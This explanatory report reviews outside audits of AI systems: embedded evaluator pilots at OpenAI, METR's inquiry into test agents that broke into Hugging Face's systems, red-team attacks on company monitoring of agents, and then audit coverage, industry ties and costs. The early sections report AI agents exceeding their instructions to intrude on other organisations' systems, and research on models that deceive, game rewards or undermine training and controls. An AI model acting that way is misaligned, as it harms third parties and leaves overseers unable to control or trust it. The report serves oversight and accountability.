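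The pilots differ a good deal in length and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out terms under which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, whereas Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to make them or their successors behave as intended. Apollo can look for such attempts during training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and can study whether a monitor would detect the relevant reasoning.

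Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). The review could show that a company test is poor, which outsiders can rarely do, but it doesn't let the staff choose freely what to test.

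Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This is one of the more useful terms in any of the agreements, because if OpenAI refuses a request for data, Apollo can at least tell readers about the limits on its work.

Some observers think the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilots may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September, but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. An assessor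 with an agreed scope may have to ask before following a problem from one team to another, which an employee can usually do freely.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The terms of one completed inquiry are public in unusual detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

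The original report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms each of these points and lets readers see what difference they made. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

The scope was the biggest limit on what the public could learn. Six of the seven questions closely matched a list METR had published the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

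The agreement left out three topics on METR's list, so the investigators did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later intrusion by agents into the company's own infrastructure.

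These questions were arguably the most important for preventing another incident. The investigators never looked for the answers, so there were none to redact. Readers know about the omissions only because OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms.

The short time mattered less than it might have, because OpenAI twice extended the planned two days at the end of July. On their first two visits the researchers had about 285 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way tends to exaggerate how many agents took part in the attack. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR believes the transcripts cover over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message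 board they used to coordinate.

OpenAI therefore deserves credit for the quality of the final evidence. But the researchers could get records only by requesting them, so a less cooperative company could have left them with the first sample. METR would then have had to publish a weaker report or none.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is easy to justify for a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done and could not rerun it to test whether, for example, it would do the same under different instructions.

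Redaction had a smaller effect. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

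OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Such changes are hard for readers to assess because nothing marks a sentence that has been softened, whereas a black bar shows where a company has removed a fact. METR says it stands by its substantive conclusions.

### Secrecy and the conditions outsiders want

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything mainly because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models. Reuters also reports a fear that evaluators could carry secrets from one company to its rivals. Goyal and colleagues add privacy as a concern, since a company's records may include personal information about its users.

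The security worry is at least partly justified. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that someone had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Still, an evaluator with access to several AI companies is an attractive target because it holds confidential information from all of them.

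The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks, but both have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely about a problem if a colleague is listening. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers talked with nine OpenAI researchers and learned much from them about how the company had assembled the data.

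A ban on working for two companies at once would make the companies harder to compare. If different people had to examine each one, it would be harder to tell whether one company took greater risks than another or just had a stricter examiner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. All four provided their most capable internal models and could redact non-public information. METR sent them the draft as notice but did not ask for their approval.

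Trade secrets are the hardest objection to resolve, because a fact may be both a secret and evidence. For instance, how a company trained a model could be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

One partial answer is to let the evaluator read the full text and judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to claim that an embarrassing fact is a trade secret.

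Outside experts have asked for more than access to the full text. METR's July proposal set out the questions investigators should answer after an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a September letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

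Even the companies' own principles leave the timing of publication open to dispute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. The public loses little if this delay ends before a model's release, but if it runs past the release, people may use the model for weeks without knowing about a fault that the company and its assessor have found.

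Inside access has still produced findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. An outsider with only a customer account could not have run either test. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both systems and published accounts of the work.

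### Payment and future access

Accenture is a second-party auditor because Anthropic pays it, however independent its staff may be in practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. With a shared fund, the evaluator would not lose its client over a critical report about one company.

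METR takes no payment from companies for independent assessments such as the Hugging Face inquiry. It can afford this because of its donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few university groups could raise that much. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's API credits in six days for the inquiry.

*OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken their work. How the researchers used the credits is more of a concern than the credits' value. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading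 about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Another company's model might have been more reliable, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

An unpaid evaluator also needs companies to invite it back. In a footnote to its report, METR acknowledges that its researchers knew, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh experience might discourage AI developers from admitting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. An academic who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account risks losing the account, but does not have to preserve a relationship with the company or negotiate the wording of a paper.

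A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would ease that pressure. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have investigated the breach without letting in any outsiders.

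## Which systems and harms get audited, and which are left out?

Most academic auditors study systems they can reach without a company's invitation, most often Google's search engine. Bandy's 2021 review, the first systematic count, covered 62 audits. Of these, 30 examined Google, eight Facebook, five Amazon and five YouTube. By type of system, 25 concerned search, 12 advertising and eight recommendations.

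Bandy also sorted the audits by the main problem each one investigated. Twenty-nine were about distortion, which means giving a misleading picture of the world, for example by favouring one party's news. Twenty-one were about discrimination, which means treating or portraying groups differently. Seven were about misjudgement, such as advertising profiles that listed unemployed people as corporate executives. Five were about exploitation, the improper use of personal information or other people's work. One of these five showed that Facebook let advertisers target users by a supposed interest in homosexuality.

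These figures show which harms researchers worried about, and audits did not always find those harms. Many auditors looked for "echo chambers", in which a search engine or news feed shows people only views they already hold, but most found little evidence of them.

Urman and colleagues found fewer than five audits of online platforms per year before 2017 and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Researchers now audit a wider range of platforms, but Google still dominates. Of the 176 audits they reviewed, 67 covered Google Search, 31 YouTube, 16 Bing, 14 Twitter and 13 Facebook. Only five covered TikTok, and Instagram and LinkedIn had two each. Baidu, Douyin, Alibaba and Yandex were the only audited platforms from outside the Western democracies.

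Every year since 2018, more than two-thirds of these audits have examined distortion. Few recent audits have examined price discrimination, although it was one of the first problems auditors studied and anyone can record an online shop's prices.

### Countries, languages and groups

The geographical skew is at least as strong. In Urman and colleagues' review, 100 audits used data from the United States, 24 from Germany and 10 from the United Kingdom. Another 44 covered a mix of countries that the reviewers could not separate. Brazil, India and Indonesia are among the world's largest democracies, but Brazil appeared in five audits, India in at most four and Indonesia in one. Among authoritarian countries, Russia appeared in seven audits and China in three.

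Three-quarters of the audits (132) focused on English. German came next with 15, followed by Spanish and Chinese with five each and Arabic with three. Only one focused on Japanese, although about 5 per cent of online content is in Japanese. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

Findings from one country may not hold in another, even if a platform runs the same software in both. A recommendation system chooses from the material available in a language, so a test of whether it favours right-leaning American news is little guide to how it behaves in a country with six parties or a censored press.

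The audits also cover few of the characteristics on which people suffer discrimination. Forty-six compared how systems treated or portrayed different groups. Of those, 38 examined gender, nearly always as either male or female. Seventeen examined age and 17 examined race, and 11 of the race studies used only American data. Three examined sexuality and three examined religion. The reviewers added a category whenever they found a new characteristic, but their final list doesn't include disability or caste.

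Where the authors work partly explains which countries get audited. Ninety-six of the audits had at least one author at an American institution and 32 had one at a German institution, compared with three for India and three for China. But researchers also study countries other than their own. Swiss institutions contributed to 15 audits, none of which focused on Switzerland, and nobody at a Russian institution contributed to the seven audits that included Russia.

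Urman and colleagues used English search terms, which could have exaggerated the skew. To check, they also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin, and found no further empirical audits. They did not report a similar check for Hindi, Arabic, Japanese or Portuguese.

### What researchers test in generative AI

Only 13 of the 176 audits examined generative AI, and seven of those examined ChatGPT. Urman and colleagues suspect they missed some generative AI audits, because people who test language models often don't call their work an algorithm audit. Two reviews from 2025 searched more widely.

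In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They scored how fully each reported on seven kinds of harm or cost, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Outsiders averaged 2.64 and developers averaged 0.77.

Those averages exaggerate the difference. The reviewers found the outside studies by searching for each harm, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every harm it left out. The scores also measure how fully evaluators described their tests, not whether the tests were sound.

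The number of outside evaluations is more informative, and the table gives it for each of Anthropic's models. A study that tested several models can count more than once.

| Harm or cost | Average score of Anthropic's own reports (0–3) | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 101 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 36 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 29 |
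| Financial cost | 0.22 | 12 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 6 |
| Environmental cost | 0 | 0 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders mostly added detail on subjects that Anthropic already covered and did little to fill the gaps in its reporting. Neither they nor Anthropic evaluated environmental impact or labour.

Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned labour. Their reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer's representative told Reuel and colleagues that "the environment has become a touchy subject", and that companies therefore report nothing. Outside attention also depended on a model's popularity. American models received the most, followed by Chinese models, while less prominent models received little.

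The other review found that researchers rarely write about particular uses of generative AI. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five large AI companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability, with the help of a language model. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words associated with high-risk uses and harms, and found them in about 6 per cent of academic papers and 4 per cent of corporate ones.

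With credit for joint papers divided, 53 academic and nine corporate papers covered medicine, 36 and nine covered finance, and 16 and five covered hiring, recruitment, advertising or marketing. Another 16 academic and six corporate papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, but none of these covered addiction or users who form relationships with chatbots.

These are rough counts of research interest, and most of the papers are not audits. Strauss and colleagues classified only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the financial ones as safety or reliability research. But the keyword search would miss a test of résumé screening whose abstract never used the words "hiring" or "recruiting". Six American universities also cannot represent academic research worldwide.

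### Systems that outsiders cannot query

None of these reviews gives a separate count for the systems that employers, lenders, welfare agencies and hospitals use to make decisions about people. Urman and colleagues left out systems that the public cannot use directly. Bandy included some systems that public authorities run, four of them in criminal justice, but excluded 13 papers on systems that were not public-facing. The hiring audits in Bandy's review mostly tested job sites that anyone could search, such as Indeed and Monster. None of the 62 audits in the review tested a system for approving loans, awarding benefits or treating patients.

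Outsiders can test some of these systems indirectly. For example, researchers can measure how employers treat candidates by sending invented job applications, but a callback does not show whether a person or a program made the choice. Researchers cannot send thousands of invented patients to a hospital, so the two best-known audits of hospital software used real patients' records.

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined one widely used product, which scores patients based on cost. A large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

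The study found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

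This happened because the software predicted the cost of future care, which its developers had used as a substitute for the need for care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. The software appeared to work well when judged by cost.

A test like the résumé experiments would probably have missed this. An auditor who submitted identical medical histories under different races would also have kept the spending records the same, and those records carried the bias. Even with unlimited queries, the auditor would have needed independent evidence of how ill the patients were. The course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, which reprints the article, includes the researchers' explanation that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data and the objective.

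After the bias was found at one hospital, the manufacturer found it in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent on one measure.

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

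*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Across 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The developer had reported 76 to 83 per cent, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, or 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale.

Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Someone with only Epic's published figure could not have discovered how much it depended on the definition of sepsis.

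Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the same version. The lowest score is worse than guessing, and the highest is about as good as Epic reported. Each test of a closed system covers only the places that open their records, so one hospital's result cannot show whether the product works elsewhere.

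When Epic replaced the model, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in a larger study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

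In both cases the researchers got their records from an academic hospital that was a customer of the software company. This may be why medicine has such detailed audits of closed systems. Universities don't run banks or welfare offices, so a researcher who wants to study the systems used there has to persuade an organisation with less interest in publishing research. But universities do hire staff, and they could let their own researchers examine the hiring software they use.

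### Does access explain the gaps?

Lack of access is the most convincing explanation for the missing audits of lending, welfare and employers' internal hiring systems. But the reviews cannot measure the size of that gap, because their definitions and search terms exclude much of the relevant work. For example, Bandy's review of 62 audits does not include the study of the health-care algorithm, although it appeared in *Science* in October 2019, within the period the review covered.

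Access may also partly explain why auditors favor search engines. Anyone can query Google without an account, whereas an auditor of Instagram usually needs accounts that behave like real users, and the platform may suspend them. Bandy suggests that legal obstacles to scraping have held back research on social media. However, researchers have come to neglect price discrimination, even though shops display their prices to anyone.

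Reuel and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether open weights lead outsiders to evaluate a model's environmental impact. Researchers can run a downloadable model on their own computers and measure the electricity it uses. Outsiders produced 18 evaluations of environmental impact for Alibaba's models, all of which were downloadable, and none for Anthropic's closed models. But they also produced none for DeepSeek's downloadable models, so open weights make such studies possible without ensuring that anyone does them.

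Labour conditions are harder to study without disclosure, because only the company and its contractors know how many people label data or review harmful material, and what they earn. Interviews with some of those workers could still show researchers what the work is like, but not how many people do it.

The gaps in language and geography have little to do with access. Urman and colleagues argue that people around the world can use the large platforms, so unequal access cannot explain why auditors study them so much more often in English. There are exceptions, such as China, which blocks Google and YouTube. But India blocks neither, and no audit focused on Hindi. A researcher in Chicago can send Google a Hindi query as easily as an English one. It is harder to know which questions matter in India and to judge the answers.

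An auditor who can change a name to suggest gender can also add a sentence that mentions a disability. But names are convenient because researchers have tested lists of them, and the laws and public debates of the United States make race and gender obvious subjects. Funding and careers probably also influence which personal characteristics auditors study.

New legal rights of access could widen the geographical gap, because the EU's Digital Services Act grants access only for research on risks in the EU. The Act helps a team in São Paulo study German elections, but not Brazilian ones.

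Reviews of published papers also cannot show why an audit is missing. Perhaps nobody thought of it, a company refused to provide the data, a university's lawyers advised against it, or the researchers found nothing and did not publish. Each would need a different remedy. Bandy's review also omits books and journalism, so some audits that appear to be missing were published elsewhere. For example, it does not count ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicts reoffending, although that investigation prompted much of the academic work on fairness.

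Surveys can find some of the projects that a search for finished papers would miss. The 2023 survey of researchers who studied the platform X, for example, counted dozens that had been cancelled or had stalled. The European regulators who handle requests for non-public data could provide a better record, because they receive each application before the research begins. If they published the subject of every request and the reason for every refusal, reviewers could start to tell which missing audits were blocked and which were never proposed.

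## How do funding, careers and industry ties shape what is studied?

Funding and career incentives might explain why researchers query Google much more often in English than in Hindi, a difference that access cannot explain. Audits cost money, and the researchers who do them need publications and jobs. Researchers have measured industry ties more carefully than other influences of this kind, although the main study covers research on social media rather than on AI models.

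### Industry ties in social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each author had been funded by, worked for, or published with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They used OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly work, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand from a separate source.

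A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the article was about another company's platform, because findings about one platform can affect its rivals.

By this test, 49 per cent of the articles had at least one author with a disclosable tie. A reader who checked the affiliations, declarations and acknowledgements could have identified a tie in only 20 per cent. A declaration of no competing interests is poor evidence of independence in this field, since 42 per cent of the 227 articles that made one had a disclosable tie.

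Only 21 per cent of authors had an industry tie, but an article counts as having one if any of its authors does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or worked with its staff, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Almost everyone with six or more of these articles had a tie.

Editors and peer reviewers often have ties too. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles, and 34 per cent of them had a disclosable tie. About 30 per cent of the 82 peer reviewers who had allowed the journals to print their names also had one. None of the articles mentioned an editor's or reviewer's tie, though reviewers may have told the journal privately.

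Articles with industry ties received roughly twice as much attention as others in citations, news coverage and policy documents. The study cannot show why. Companies may publicise work they like, but they also hold data that lead to striking papers, and they may prefer to work with scientists who are already prominent.

Industry ties also varied by subject. The team grouped the articles by the references they shared. Ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, the group most likely to reveal harms that come from the platform itself. The other three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, were close to the average.

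### The 80 per cent estimate

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that 80 per cent of the articles had an industry tie somewhere in their writing or evaluation, which they call "industrial saturation". They started with 194 articles that had a known tie through an author or editor. They assumed that each of the other 101 had two anonymous reviewers, who were as likely to have ties as the named reviewers (29.9 per cent).

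The chance that at least one of two such reviewers has a tie is 1 − 0.701², or about 51 per cent. That adds about 51 articles, for a total of 245 out of 295, or 83 per cent. The published estimate is a little lower, at 79.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent credible range of 74 to 85.

Reviewers who agree to publish their names may have more or fewer ties than those who don't, and 82 people is a small sample. The share of articles counted as tied also depends heavily on the definition. If 30 per cent of reviewers in a field have a tie, about half of all articles will count as tied through their two reviewers alone, even if no author or editor has ever dealt with a company. One joint paper with a Microsoft engineer also counts as much as a large grant from Meta.

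The 49 per cent figure for authors is safer to quote because it comes from records of actual ties, but it is probably too low. When the team compared editors' CVs with the public data, only 14 per cent of the years in which the editors had received company money appeared in both. However, many of the missing ties may belong to people the study had already counted.

Outsiders can't recheck individual cases because the team withheld the dataset to avoid identifying people. The authors do disclose their industry ties. West, for example, was named as senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and two of the authors belong to a research centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft.

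### Why a tie does not show bias

An industry tie alone does not prove that a study is wrong or that its author softened the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for bias only in the choice of subject and did not compare the conclusions of articles with and without ties. They also could not tell whether company money had changed what scientists studied or had gone to scientists who already studied subjects convenient to the companies.

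The second possibility can distort a field without any misconduct. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an earlier essay by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), describes how this "industrial selection" works. Scientists differ in their methods and interests, and a company funds those whose approach tends to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. With more money, these scientists publish more, win promotion, and become the editors and reviewers who judge other scientists' work. The essay cites a precedent in heart medicine, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective.

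A company can also fund sound research on other causes of a harm linked to its products. Coca-Cola, for example, funded studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity. The essay argues that technology companies have similarly supported work on users' behaviour rather than on platform design. The pattern of subjects in the 295 articles is consistent with that argument but does not prove it.

Evidence that sponsorship affects conclusions comes mainly from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a review of nutrition studies in which those funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry money. For technology, the 2025 essay gives individual cases. In one, Meta's own researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) when they reported that Facebook improved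 well-being. The 2020 election collaboration between Meta and academics was stricter and corrected for multiple comparisons. After correction, a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant (adjusted value 0.076), although it would have met the 0.1 threshold.

The correction was good practice. The problem is that the two papers held benefits to a lower standard than harms, and only the benefits met theirs. However, this is a single comparison, and critics chose it to make a point.

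González-Bailón and Lazer, academics who worked with Meta, agree in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) that companies have too much power over access to data. But they strongly dispute another team's claim that recent collaborations let industry partners control how researchers coded the variables.

### Does the same apply to audits of AI models?

The 49 per cent figure does not apply directly to chatbot audits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched for articles about social media, and the four companies they checked do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Chatbot auditors also depend less on the company they study. Anyone can buy access to a model and send it prompts, whereas a researcher who wants to change what Facebook's users see generally needs Meta's help.

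AI research generally has closer links to industry than social media research does. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Almost 28 per cent had an author who worked for a company, compared with 8 per cent of the social media articles. Among papers from 2024, the share was more than a third. These links are at least visible, because the affiliation is printed under the author's name.

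Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined funding statements in almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 per cent of papers acknowledged money from large technology companies. Twelve per cent of those became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers that had only other funding and 2 per cent of papers that listed none. The difference may reflect which researchers the companies choose to fund.

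Neither study covered authors' earlier grants and collaborations, which made up most of the ties in the social media articles. They also did not separate audits from papers that present a new model or method. It is therefore reasonable to expect undeclared ties among auditors of AI models, but there is no good estimate of how many.

Many authors don't have to declare conflicts of interest. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in Bosten and Kleinberg's data, did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in February 2025. They suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that Bak-Coleman wants editors of journals that already have disclosure rules to review the social media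 research they have published and correct missing declarations. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) reports that philosophers, whose links with industry have grown quickly, petitioned their journals to require disclosure.

### Researchers who refuse company money

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which ran the 2023 survey about X, represents researchers who take no money from large technology companies. In October 2026 it published another survey of its members, *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*. Of the AI researchers who answered, 72 per cent named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. Among all respondents, 55 per cent said their personal safety was getting worse.

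The launch announcement does not give the number of respondents, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 55 per cent figure would be about 10 percentage points, even if they were a random sample of the members.

The survey's respondents were probably not a random sample of the group's members, and the members are not typical of people who study technology. The group campaigns for better data access and more funding, and a researcher who works happily with Meta could not be a member. The survey is a useful record of what concerns this group, but it can't show how common those concerns are elsewhere. Its safety question measures a sense of decline, not the number of threats.

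In the Coalition's 2025 survey, 85 per cent of respondents named funding as their biggest challenge and nearly 70 per cent reported safety or security threats, according to *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*. The two surveys used different questions, so their results do not show a trend.

### Is money moving from present harms to long-term risks?

The Coalition also claims that funders are abandoning research on present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, in favour of distant threats. It attributes this to US government grant cuts and to private foundations' fear that the Trump administration will sue or otherwise target them if they pay for work on subjects such as discrimination. That leaves funders with close links to Silicon Valley, who, in the Coalition's view, are more interested in existential risk than in the effects of commercial products.

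A much larger survey supports part of this. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* surveyed 4,003 American researchers in many disciplines about recent laws and policies. One in five had avoided certain topics because of state laws, and the share was 29 per cent in states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar subjects. Eight per cent had lost a federal grant in 2025. The survey did not cover audits, but a cautious researcher in one of those states might drop an audit for racial bias.

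The other part of the claim, that the money has gone to long-term risks instead, remains an assertion. Testing it would take several years of grant totals by subject, which the Coalition's announcement doesn't include. METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months, so there is clearly money for work on frontier models, but those donors might never have paid for a study of hiring software.

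Funders of work on long-term risk start from the size of the possible harm. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest, and its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It chooses causes by how important and neglected they are and how much extra money could achieve. On this reasoning, a company can correct a biased hiring model after someone exposes it, but people might be unable to recover from losing control of a far more capable system. The research therefore has to come before the harm, when there is little direct evidence to study.

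Events have strengthened that case. During 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each intruded on other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. The Coalition's word "speculative" no longer fits research on agents that exceed their instructions, even if it fits research on AI sentience, the Coalition's main example.

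None of this is a reason to give discrimination audits less money. They are cheap enough that a funder could support many of them for a small fraction of what it spends on frontier risk.

### What an audit costs

The price of an audit depends mostly on whether the system answers a question or carries out a long task. The hiring audit described earlier needed 1,570 queries for each of two groups to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, if each query contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each answer 100, the audit would cost about $70 with Claude and less than 50 cents with Gemini. If Claude wrote another 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost would rise to about $540.

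Agents cost far more, because each task can take dozens of steps, each with at least one call to the model. The first three rows below come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which collected the prices of running three frontier models in June 2026. The rest come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| Test | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One model, 500 software repairs | $715–$935 |
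| GAIA | One model, 165 general assistant tasks | $122–$1,305 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One model, 517 repairs involving images | $641–$2,270 |
| PaperBench | One agent, replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once | About $40,000 |
| The same, eight times | As above | About $320,000 |

The leaderboard cost $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or about $1.84 each. At that rate, testing whether a recruitment agent treats two groups differently would cost an auditor roughly $5,800 for the 3,140 runs, about 80 times the cost of asking Claude Opus 4.1 for simple answers.

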